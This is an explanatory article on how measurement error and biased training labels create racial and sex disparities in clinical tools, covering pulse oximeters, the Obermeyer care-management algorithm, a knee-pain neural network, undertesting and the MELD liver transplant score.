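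An hour's delay may not matter much by itself. In a follow-up by the same group, *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (2023), patients whose need for treatment the oximeter initially hid were treated after a median of 7.3 hours, compared with 6.5 hours for the others. They also had 2.4 times the odds of returning to the hospital. These associations did not differ detectably by race, which suggests that a misleading reading harms Black and white patients about equally, though Black patients get one more often. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of such studies, found the evidence on harm insufficient for firm conclusions. Misleading readings and bad outcomes can share a cause, such as poor circulation, which can both disturb the reading and make a patient more likely to die.

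### Studies that measure skin tone

Hospital records contain race but not skin tone. Martin, Johns and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, reviewed 44 studies and found that only 11 had measured skin tone, covering 1.1% of the participants.

The largest study to do so since then is *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), which tested five fingertip models that England's health service had lent to COVID-19 patients at home. In 24 intensive care units, staff clipped the devices to 903 patients just before drawing arterial blood, which gave 11,018 paired measurements. They measured skin tone on the back of the hand with a spectrophotometer, which records how much light of each color the skin reflects.

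At the same SaO2, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin, depending on the oximeter model. This small difference had a large effect around the thresholds. The home scheme told patients to seek medical help if their reading fell to 94%. Patients with dark skin had fewer false alarms, but their low oxygen levels were missed more often. When SaO2 was 92% or lower, 7.6% to 62.2% of readings on dark skin were above 94%, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin.

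The choice of device also mattered a great deal. The model that performed best on dark skin missed 7.6% of low values there, a smaller share than the worst model missed on light skin. A_rms did not reveal the problem because it showed no consistent pattern across skin tones.

All five models read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high, so at high saturations the upward shift on dark skin brought readings closer to the true value. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) summarizes EquiOx, a San Francisco study of 631 intensive care patients. The median reading was 1.7 points too low overall and too low in every skin tone group, but it was less so on dark skin, by an adjusted half a point. On average, then, the oximeter was more accurate for patients with dark skin. But a fifth of readings were too high,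 which is the dangerous kind of error, and these were more common in patients with dark skin.

Some studies find no effect of skin tone. The oximeter manufacturer Masimo announced that its device produced no hidden hypoxemia at any skin tone in critically ill patients, Respiratory Therapy reported. The finding came from an exploratory analysis of a small feasibility study, which could easily miss an uncommon event. Martin, Doidge and colleagues also cite a study of 400 hospital patients in which skin tone made no difference, though its researchers judged skin tone by eye. Since the five English models differed so much from one another, some devices may well have little or no skin tone error.

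### Why laboratory and hospital results differ

Laboratory volunteers are healthy, sit still and have good blood flow to their fingers. Intensive care patients often have low blood pressure or take drugs that narrow the blood vessels in their hands, and both weaken the pulse the device relies on. Poor blood flow also increases the error caused by skin tone. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in a Commercial Smartphone and Smartwatch Device* acknowledges that tests on healthy volunteers don't show how accurate a device is in patients with poor circulation.

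Laboratory studies also cover lower oxygen levels than hospital studies, taking volunteers down to about 70% saturation, where the skin tone error tends to be largest. In the English study, the median SaO2 was 96%, and only 16% of samples were at 92% or below. A hospital average therefore describes mostly patients with plenty of oxygen, whose readings matter least. Studies of hospital records are also noisier because a patient's oxygen can change in the ten minutes between the reading and the blood sample, and because they use race in place of skin tone.

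Laboratory tests can still detect the problem when they include enough people with dark skin. Martin, Doidge and colleagues describe one test in which nine of 11 fingertip devices performed worse on the darkest skin.

### Judging oxygen by eye

Before oximeters, clinicians looked for cyanosis, a blue tinge in the skin, lips or tongue. In 1947, Julius Comroe and Stella Botelho tested this method by having healthy people breathe low-oxygen mixtures while 127 observers, mostly medical students, recorded whether they looked normal, slightly blue or definitely blue. Schwartz reports in *Remembering the Classics* that at saturations of 81% to 85%, only 49% of the students and 53% of the physicians saw definite cyanosis.

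*Clinical Methods* (1990), a textbook edited by Walker, Hall and Hurst, reports that 6% of observers saw definite cyanosis at saturations of 96% to 100%. One physician watched the same person four times within 40 minutes and first noticed definite cyanosis at saturations of 84%, 77%, 94% and 82%.

The textbook also states that saturation may have to fall 3 to 6 points further before cyanosis shows in Black patients. If half of observers notice cyanosis at 83% in a patient with light skin, half would notice it at 77% to 80% in a Black patient. This rough estimate is several times the difference of 0.6 to 1.5 points in the English oximeters. An oximeter thus seems both more accurate and less biased than the eye.

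The effect of pulse oximeters on the gap in missed cases between patients with dark and light skin is less clear. At a saturation of 90%, observers probably miss low oxygen in most patients of any skin color, so the gap can't be large. An oximeter catches many of these cases, but more of them in patients with light skin, so it can reduce misses in both groups and still widen the gap.

*Systematic review of Apgar scores & cyanosis* (Fair, Furness and colleagues, 2024) found that judging cyanosis by eye was also unreliable in newborns of all skin tones. In a study of 93 babies, the lips were the best place to look, yet observers saw cyanosis there in 28% of cases where oxygen was normal and missed it in more than a quarter of cases where saturation was 80% to 89%. Judging color by eye can also make Black babies seem less healthy than they are. The Apgar score, a quick check of a newborn's condition,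 gives full marks for color to a baby who is "pink all over". Black babies lose more points on color even after researchers account for the oxygen and acid levels in their cord blood. Fair and colleagues conclude that oximetry is more reliable than looking, although one study of premature babies found that oximetry overestimated SaO2 by 1.7 points in Black babies and 0.7 in white ones.

However, the human baseline included more than looking at the skin. Clinicians also noticed fast breathing and confusion, and could test arterial blood when they were worried. If they see an oximeter reading of 94%, they may decide not to order that test. Oximeters could therefore have made care worse for some patients with dark skin who would otherwise have had the test, but no study described here measures how many.

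### When other algorithms use the reading

Many clinical rules use SpO2 as an input. Putcha and colleagues give three US examples: a triage handbook for emergency nurses, a severity score for blood clots in the lung, and Medicare's eligibility rules for home oxygen. Researchers validated the clot score with SaO2, but popular online versions also accept SpO2. If a score adds points when saturation is below 90%, a patient with an SaO2 of 89% and an SpO2 of 91% doesn't get those points, even though the score itself is sound.

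In sleep medicine, a common rule counts an interruption in breathing only if the oximeter shows a drop in oxygen saturation of at least 4 percentage points. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports on a November study by Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues, who used data from two large US cohorts. They identified breathing events from airflow and checked how many met the oxygen rule. The proportion that did was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one cohort and 20% lower in the other. For a patient who should have 18 qualifying events an hour, a 20% undercount gives about 14, which can change the diagnosis from moderate to mild sleep apnea.

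Scores based on changes in heart rate showed no comparable racial difference. They were also associated with later heart disease or death in Black participants, whereas the oxygen-based scores were not. These results, and the weaker response to falling oxygen in the pigs' pigmented skin, suggest that the oximeter undercounts breathing events in Black participants. But the study did not compare the readings with arterial blood, so some of the difference could be real, for instance if the Black participants' breathing events were shorter.

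An AI model that uses SpO2 inherits the error in the same way. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict which patients will deteriorate. The true risk is 8% at an SaO2 of 92% and rises by 2 percentage points for each point that SaO2 falls. One patient in ten has dark skin and a reading 2 points too high. Among patients with a reading of 92%, nine in ten have a risk of 8%, and the tenth has an SaO2 of 90% and a risk of 12%. The model predicts the average risk, 8.4%, for all of them. If an alarm sounds when the predicted risk reaches 8%, it sounds for patients with light skin when their SaO2 falls to 92%, but for patients with dark skin only when it falls to 90% and their true risk is 12%.

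Adding skin tone as an input would let this model learn that the same oximeter reading can mean different oxygen levels in different patients. Adding race would help less. Neither would help if the hospital had trained the model to predict a low oximeter reading instead of deterioration, because the error would then be in the outcome as well as the input. An audit against later oximeter readings could find such a model equally accurate for everyone.

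### Why not correct the reading for race?

One remedy would be to subtract a point or two from Black patients' readings, or to set a higher target for these patients. According to *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, Jubran and Tobin's results suggested a target of 95% for Black patients and 92% for white patients. A higher target would catch more hidden hypoxemia, and a hospital that knew its devices well might accept it as a stopgap. However, some patients whose readings were right would receive unnecessary oxygen or further tests.

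Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' readings has several weaknesses as a permanent correction. Skin tone varies widely within racial groups, so the rule would overcorrect Black patients with lighter skin and leave out dark-skinned patients from southern India. The size of the error also depends on the device and the patient's oxygen level. In EquiOx, the median reading was already too low on dark skin, so subtracting anything would have made the average error worse. Subtraction also doesn't reduce the scatter, which was larger in Black patients in the 1990 study.

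Skin tone would be a better input than race because it is much closer to the cause of the measurement error. But *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites* (2025) notes that hospitals don't routinely measure or record it.

The kidney equations were criticized for including race, but oximeters are criticized for ignoring skin color, so a policy of removing race from clinical algorithms would have changed the equations and not the oximeters. The kidney coefficient was also printed in the equation, where anyone could criticize it, while an oximeter's calibration curve is a trade secret.

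Yet oximeters have much the same statistical problem as kidney equations. Two people with equal blood oxygen can produce different values of R, just as two people with equal kidney function can have different creatinine. Recruiting more volunteers with dark skin to fit a single oximeter curve would probably only move the error between groups, as reweighting the race-free kidney equation did. Readings would fall for everybody, so the device would miss fewer cases of low oxygen on dark skin but raise more false alarms on light skin. Closing the gap requires measuring pigment or using a signal that pigment doesn't affect, much as kidney equations can use cystatin C, which depends far less on muscle than creatinine does. Putcha and colleagues list several attempts, including other colors of light and polarized light, but know of none that works across all skin tones and oxygen levels.

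## The outcome an algorithm is trained to predict

The outcome a model is trained to predict is called its label. Developers seldom have a record of what they want to know, such as how ill a patient is, so they use something the hospital already collects, such as a bill, a diagnosis or a test result. A model trained to predict low oximeter readings, for example, also learns the oximeter's errors. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, use "label bias" for cases where the relationship between the label and the real target differs systematically between groups.

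### A perfect prediction of the wrong thing

Suppose that each patient's label falls short of their true need by an amount s, which depends on their group:

label = true need − s

A model that predicts the label perfectly gives each patient a score equal to their label. If two patients have the same need, the one from the group with the larger shortfall s gets a lower score, and the gap equals the difference between the two groups' shortfalls.

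In an invented example, need is the cost of the care a patient should get next year, and the label is what insurers pay. White patients get $1,000 less care than they need and Black patients $3,000 less. Each group has 100 patients, with needs spread evenly from $5,000 to $25,000. A clinic wants to help everyone who needs at least $15,000 of care, so it selects patients with a score of $15,000 or more.

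| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Need at least $15,000 of care | 50 | 50 |
| Selected | 45 | 35 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 30% |
| Need of a patient who scores $15,000 | $16,000 | $18,000 |
| Spending on a patient who scores $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |

An auditor who compares the scores with spending finds no error in either group. More data or a better network can't help, because the model already predicts its label perfectly. If the shortfall were $2,000 in both groups, every score would be too low, but the clinic could fix that by lowering its cutoff to $13,000. The bias comes only from the difference between the groups. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, consider this kind of bias harder to detect than others.

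The model doesn't need race as an input to do this, because last year's spending has the same shortfall. Adding inputs can make the problem worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that developers should leave out an input that, given the other inputs, is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Missed appointments could be such an input, because patients who can't get to the clinic may be sicker but cost less. A model that predicts spending would then lower their scores when it should raise them.

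### The care-management algorithm

The best-documented harmful case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programs, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied this algorithm.

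The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted costs for the program. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who decided whether they would benefit.

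The algorithm was close to unbiased when judged by costs but badly biased when judged by illness. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes and more severe anemia than white patients with the same score.

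The bias arose because the algorithm was trained to predict cost, and Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. A simple comparison of averages would have hidden this gap, because Black patients were sicker (1.9 active illnesses each against 1.2) and so cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540). Obermeyer and colleagues could not establish why Black patients got less care than equally ill white patients, but they suggest barriers such as transport, work and child care, as well as doctors' prejudices and patients' lower trust.

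Comparing selection rates would also have been misleading. The algorithm automatically identified too few Black patients, given how much sicker they were, but it could seem to favor them because they made up 17.7% of those identified and only 11.9% of the sample.

To measure the effect of changing the label, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of the data, again without race, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores. "Avoidable" costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

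| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The selected patients would have accounted for somewhat less of the hospital's spending, which matters if the program is meant to save money, but such programs don't reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent crises, and they increase spending on primary care.

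The paper's abstract reports a much larger effect, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. That increase comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used each patient's actual illnesses in the year the algorithm was predicting, so no real algorithm could match it. The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a developer could achieve.

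The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then trained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, and left everything else unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This did not require adding race to the model or forcing its error rates to be equal across groups. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) argues that popular fairness constraints, such as equal error rates, often worsen outcomes for marginalized groups.

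### What the doctors did

The human baseline is harder to establish. Doctors made many of the enrollment decisions, so Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the patients who enrolled (1.3% of the sample) with those other rules would have chosen.

| Who enters the program | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Patients actually enrolled | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random draw from patients with the same scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
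| Sickest patients, by prediction, with the same scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted costs | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Enrollment differed little from a random draw among patients with the same scores. The doctors corrected little if any of the algorithm's bias, and by this measure they didn't pick out the sicker patients. This may underestimate the doctors' judgment, because the program also had eligibility rules, such as which practice a patient attended, and doctors may have chosen patients who seemed likely to take part.

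But these doctors had seen the algorithm's output, and the hospital asked them only about patients above the 55th percentile. The study proves that the algorithm was much worse than it could have been with another label, but it therefore can't show whether enrollment was more equal with the algorithm than it would have been if doctors had chosen patients alone. Black patients visited outpatient clinics less often than white patients (4.3 times a year against 4.9) despite being sicker, so doctors who referred the people they saw most might also have left out Black patients.

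### A network that predicted pain

In 2021, a team that included two of the same researchers described a case where the choice of label had the opposite effect. Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than white patients, even when their X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress or isolation, which would call for social or psychological help. The other is that radiologists overlook something in the knee. They grade damage from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed decades ago from studies of white British patients.

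The team used the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people aged 45 to 79 who had arthritis of the knee or a high risk of it. Participants answered questions about pain in each knee, which gave a score from 0 (worst) to 100. The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients and set aside another 1,295 patients for testing. The network received only the X-ray as input and was trained mainly to predict the patient's pain score. The researchers also trained it to reproduce the radiologists' descriptions of the joint, which steered it toward medically meaningful features.

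Black patients in the test set had pain scores 10.6 points worse on average than the other patients, 97% of whom were white. The researchers then used a regression to compare patients whose knees were equally damaged, first according to the radiologists' grade and then according to the network's prediction.

| Damage measured by | Remaining racial gap in pain | Share of the gap accounted for |
|---|---|---|
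| No adjustment | 10.6 points | |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 43% is 33% to 56%. The network also accounted for more of the gap in pain between richer and poorer patients than the grade did (32% against 16%).

This could affect who gets a new knee, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get surgery. The researchers simulated a rule under which a knee qualifies for surgery if it has both severe pain and a grade of at least 3. They then replaced the grade with the network's score, but still counted the same number of knees as severely damaged. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%, and the share that were severely painful but did not qualify fell from 51% to 40%.

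To check their method, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict the radiologists' grades. It explained 87% of the variation in grades, while the pain network explained 16% of the variation in pain. By the usual measures of accuracy, the network trained on grades would have seemed far more successful, but even if it had predicted the grades perfectly, it would have accounted for only 9% of the racial gap in pain.

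### Checking that the network did not just read race

Neural networks can often identify a patient's race from an X-ray. A network that did so could predict more pain for every Black patient, which would shrink the unexplained racial gap in pain even if the network had learned nothing about knees.

The network predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients alone and among non-Black patients alone, which it couldn't have done if its score reflected only race. When the researchers added race, income and education to the regression, the coefficient on the network's score fell only from 0.94 to 0.83. They also trained the network on four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, the network accounted for 31% of the racial gap in these tests, compared with 7% for the grade.

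These checks rule out a network that detects only race, but not one that detects damage and then adjusts its prediction for race. Another experiment gives a better idea of how much that adjustment could matter. The researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, so the network could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times as much for networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients.

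About a third of the improvement over the grade remains when the network can't have learned a link between being Black and pain. The researchers attribute the rest to the diversity of the training data. Kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients would explain it, but a racial signal in the images might also explain some of it, and the experiment can't separate the two.

The researchers also made heat maps, which show the parts of an X-ray that most influence a prediction. The maps highlighted the knee joint, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans. The network was moderately accurate, but its heat maps were spurious.

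The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, so its score is much more informative about the average difference between groups than about a particular patient's pain. The researchers couldn't determine which features of the knee it was using. They also didn't test it in patient care, so nobody knows whether surgeons would follow it or whether the additional patients would benefit from a new knee. The grade has a similar weakness, since no trial had shown that the benefit of surgery depends on how the X-ray looks.

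### Labels that depend on who gets tested

Many models predict a diagnosis that depends on a laboratory test. The test results are selective labels, known only for patients whom clinicians chose to test, and developers often record everyone else as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) notes that this practice is used in many models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

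Suppose 100 of every 1,000 white patients and 100 of every 1,000 Black patients have a serious infection, and doctors test 80 of the infected white patients but only 60 of the infected Black patients. The records then show infection rates of 8% and 6%, although the true rate in both groups is 10%. A model that can infer race from its other inputs will predict those recorded rates. If doctors use its predictions to decide whom to test, they will test Black patients even less, and the next model will learn from records with more missed cases.

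Unequal testing doesn't always bias a model against the group that gets fewer tests. If the two groups have the same risk and the model's inputs don't distinguish them, the model predicts 7% for everybody, which is too low by the same amount for both groups. If the skipped tests would all have come back negative, the labels are still correct. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens also prove that, under simplified assumptions, a model can still rank patients equally well in both groups when doctors undertest the group with the lower risk. The danger of bias is greater when doctors undertest the group with the higher risk.

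*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) measured how unequal testing was in emergency visits at teaching hospitals in Boston and Ann Arbor. It matched Black and white patients on age, sex, main complaint and the urgency score that a nurse assigns on arrival. These are the Boston results, and those in Ann Arbor were similar.

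| Share of matched visits with the test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture (for infection) | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin (for heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% |

Before matching, the difference in blood count testing was 9.1 points, so the patients' age, sex, complaint and urgency accounted for most of it. The remaining difference was small. Black patients got about 8% fewer blood cultures, compared with 25% fewer tests among infected patients in the invented example. They got more troponin tests, so a model that predicts heart attacks could have less complete labels for white patients. The matching may hide some inequality if nurses underrate the urgency of Black patients' problems, although the results were similar without the urgency score.

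*Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* (Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues, 2024) found a larger difference in scans and other major tests. The study examined 3.7 million hospital encounters in four states that ended with a vague diagnosis such as chest pain or fainting. Among patients sent home from the emergency department, Black patients had 0.74 times white patients' odds of getting a related test. If 34% of white patients got one, about 28% of comparable Black patients would. The difference was smaller for patients kept under observation and absent for those admitted to the hospital.

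A vague final diagnosis usually means that any tests done were negative, so this study may have measured overtesting of white patients rather than undertesting of Black patients. Ellenbogen and colleagues consider both possible. Only missed cases would bias a model's labels, because a healthy patient is recorded as healthy with or without a scan. The evidence shows that testing is unequal, but it doesn't show how many diagnoses are missing from the records as a result.

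### Copying clinicians or correcting them

An algorithm trained to predict human decisions learns whatever bias those decisions contained. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes an algorithm that St. George's Medical School used to help choose its students. It had learned from earlier admissions decisions and screened out women and racial minorities, so the school withdrew it. Hospital bills also record human decisions, though less obviously, because they list only care that somebody agreed to provide.

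The pain network was trained on patients' own reports of pain, so its predictions could differ from the radiologists' grades and still be correct. They could also reveal a weakness in the grading scale that a network trained to predict the grades would have repeated.

But patients' reports depend on more than damage. People differ in what they call severe, and painkillers improve the scores of those who take them. Black patients in the knee study had about twice the odds of receiving opioids. If stress or poor sleep makes Black patients' pain worse at the same level of damage, the label overstates their damage, the opposite of the cost label's error. Giving the network only the X-ray limits this problem, because it can then learn only about pain associated with something visible in the image. This protection is incomplete if the image also reveals race.

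The better labels in the care-management study have weaknesses too. A chronic condition counts only after someone has diagnosed it, and patients who see doctors less often are likely to have more undiagnosed illness. The model that predicted chronic conditions may therefore still have underestimated how sick Black patients were. Avoidable costs depend partly on whether a patient has a regular doctor or goes to the emergency department instead. The program also needed to predict which patients would benefit most from a nurse's help, and those aren't necessarily the sickest.

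Developers can look for some of these problems without knowing the true outcome. Coston proposes testing whether a model predicts several reasonable stand-ins for the target better than it predicts something it shouldn't be measuring. For example, a depression score should predict signs of depression better than it predicts chronic pain. When Coston tried the test on university admissions, the model passed for gender but not for race. Failing is inconclusive because the test can miss a real difference, and passing doesn't prove that the stand-ins are unbiased. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) suggests changing the inputs instead, by basing predictions on criteria that experts define with the real target in mind.

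The most direct remedy is to measure the target itself. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behavior, from those that are merely hard to collect, such as a detailed assessment of a patient's health needs. Assessing every patient this way would be too expensive for a health system, but it could assess a few hundred drawn at random from each group and check whether patients with the same score need the same amount of care.

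## What happened when algorithms replaced or advised people

Researchers can run an algorithm on stored records to learn what it would have recommended. But to learn whether care became more equal, they need to compare decisions made before and after the algorithm was introduced, or decisions made by people working with and without it. Few studies do this, and several of the most informative concern organ transplants, because national registries follow everyone on the waiting list, including patients who never get an organ.

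### A blood-test score for liver transplants

Until 2002, a US patient's place in line for a donated liver depended on how long they had waited and how ill doctors judged them to be. Doctors scored illness in only three broad classes. Two of the score's inputs, fluid in the abdomen and confusion, were subjective (Dureja and Lucey, 2009, *Disparities in liver transplantation in the post–model for end-stage liver disease era*). Patients in intensive care had priority, and Richard Freeman, who chaired the committee behind the replacement system, told HealthDay that some doctors admitted patients there to move them up the list.

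Waiting time favored patients who joined the list early. Duke Health's *Liver Transplantation* explains that Black patients tended to join later, with more advanced disease, and often lost out to white patients who had joined earlier and in better health.

In February 2002 the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) score took over. It uses three blood tests: bilirubin, a pigment that a healthy liver clears; INR, which rises when blood takes longer to clot; and creatinine, which is also used in the kidney equations.

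MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Scores run from 6 to 40, and a higher score means a higher risk of dying within three months. Livers go first to the patients with the highest scores. Race is not an input. Patients whose risk the blood tests miss, such as those with liver cancer, can get extra points under separate rules.

Dureja and Lucey discuss a study by Cynthia Moylan and colleagues (2008) that compared 21,895 patients who joined the list between 1996 and 2000 with 23,793 who joined between 2002 and 2006. The table shows what happened to them within three years. The last column gives Black patients' odds relative to white patients', adjusted for other differences, so 1 means equal odds.

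| | Black patients | White patients | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died or became too sick, before MELD | 27.0% | 21.7% | 1.51 |
| Died or became too sick, after MELD | 26.5% | 22.0% | 0.96 |
| Received a liver, before MELD | 61.6% | 66.9% | 0.75 |
| Received a liver, after MELD | 47.5% | 45.5% | 1.04 |

The raw gap in the first outcome barely changed, from 5.3 to 4.5 percentage points, yet the adjusted difference disappeared. Both can happen if a larger share of Black patients than white patients are severely ill when they join the list. In an invented example, 15% of moderately ill patients and 35% of severely ill patients die or become too sick, whatever their race. If 35% of white patients and 57.5% of Black patients are severely ill when they join, the overall rates are 22.0% and 26.5%, the same as the real figures after 2002.

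Black patients did join the list sicker, with a median MELD score of 16 against 14 for white patients. In the earlier period, adjustment had the opposite effect, raising the odds ratio from about 1.33, based on the raw percentages, to 1.51. Black patients were about three years younger on average, which should have helped them, so the old system probably treated them worse than the raw gap suggested.

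The odds ratio fell from 1.51 to 0.96, a larger drop than chance would usually produce (p is about 0.02). The finding that race was "no longer significant" is weak evidence by itself, because the 95% confidence interval for the later odds ratio runs from 0.74 to 1.26. The study has no control group, since the whole country switched at once, and other things also changed. For example, the share of white patients who received a liver within three years fell by 21 percentage points, compared with 14 points for Black patients.

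MELD seems to have removed most of the racial bias in who gets a liver among patients already on the list, but it did not determine who joined the list. Dureja and Lucey stress that the study begins at listing, so it leaves out people whose doctors never referred them and people whom transplant centers turned away. The remaining 4.5-point disparity arose largely before anyone calculated a score.

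Lung allocation followed in 2005, when a score based on medical need replaced a system based mainly on waiting time. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023) reports that under the old system, 43.8% of Black patients and 30.8% of white patients died or became too sick for a transplant within three years. Under the new system, 14.0% of Black patients and 13.3% of white patients did, so even the raw gap nearly closed.

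### Why the same score set women back

MELD narrowed the gap between Black and white patients, but the gap between women and men grew. Before MELD, 64.8% of women and 67.6% of men received a liver within three years. Afterwards, 39.9% of women and 48.7% of men did, so the gap grew from 2.8 to 8.8 percentage points. Women also became significantly more likely than men to die or become too sick for a transplant.

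Part of the reason is creatinine. Women have less muscle on average, so they have less creatinine at the same kidney function. Under the 2021 kidney equation, a man with a creatinine of 2.0 has the same eGFR as a woman of his age with a creatinine of 1.57. If their other results are equal, the difference in their MELD scores is

9.57 × ln(2.0 ÷ 1.57) = 2.3 points

and the man is ahead in the line although his kidneys are no worse. This is close to a published estimate of up to 2.4 points.

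The same arithmetic may have helped Black patients. In the kidney study by Hsu and colleagues, Black patients had about 11% more creatinine than others with the same kidney function, a difference that adds about one point to a MELD score. The figure is only a rough guide, because those patients had kidney disease rather than liver failure, and liver failure wastes muscle. Still, MELD may have closed the racial gap partly because its measurement error favored the group that had been behind.

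Creatinine doesn't account for everything. Women are smaller on average, and a large liver may not fit a small patient. Men are also more likely to have liver cancer, which brings extra points.

MELD 3.0, which US transplant centers have used since July 13, 2023, was meant to correct this. According to OPTN, the national transplant network, it gives every female candidate 1.33 extra points and adds albumin, a protein made by the liver. It also caps creatinine at 3.0 instead of 4.0. If both people in the pair above have an albumin of 2.5, the woman still loses about 2.3 points through creatinine and gets 1.33 back. That doesn't prove the bonus is too small, because MELD 3.0 predicts death, and two people with equal kidney function may differ in their risk of dying.

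Sex is a proxy variable in the liver score, much as race was in the kidney equations. The transplant network began to require race-free kidney estimates in 2022 and added sex to the liver score a year later. Tejedor, Bellón and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents*, object that all women get the points regardless of how severe their liver disease is, and that patients with little muscle will probably remain at a disadvantage as long as the score relies on creatinine. Someone also has to decide who counts as female, and the registration form's instructions for "sex for the purposes of adult MELD calculation" take into account whether a transgender candidate is on hormone therapy.

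A more direct remedy is to replace creatinine with an estimate of kidney function. A British score called GEMA-Na does this, using a kidney equation that already accounts for sex. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* (Rodríguez-Perálvarez, de la Rosa et al., 2024) tested it on 6,071 patients who joined the Spanish liver transplant waiting list. Women had lower creatinine than men but worse estimated kidney function, and their adjusted risk of dying or becoming too sick for a transplant within 90 days was 57% higher. Sex no longer predicted this outcome once the analysis included either GEMA-Na or MELD 3.0. Among patients without tumors, GEMA-Na ranked risk somewhat more accurately than MELD 3.0, scoring 0.753 against 0.726 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

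### Whether the extra points worked

Women's access to livers improved quickly. *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* (Plasencia, 2025) compared the year before the change with the year after. For every 100 years that patients spent on the list, transplants rose from 79 to 112 among women and from 92 to 109 among men. New technology had increased the supply of usable livers, which helps explain why both rates rose.

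Deaths are harder to interpret. The evidence includes Plasencia's official report, slides from the US transplant registry (SRTR, 2024), a release from the US liver society (AASLD, *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women*), and a multi-center comparison (UPMC, *MELD 3.0*, 2025). The most critical study is *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026). The table shows how much worse women did than men.

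| | Outcome | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasencia | Deaths or removals as too sick, per 100 years of waiting | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| SRTR | Deaths or removals as too sick, per 100 years of waiting | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| AASLD | Died or became too sick within 90 days | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| UPMC | Survival at 90 days | 2.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Di Napoli and colleagues | Survival at 180 days | 0.95 points | 0.51 points |

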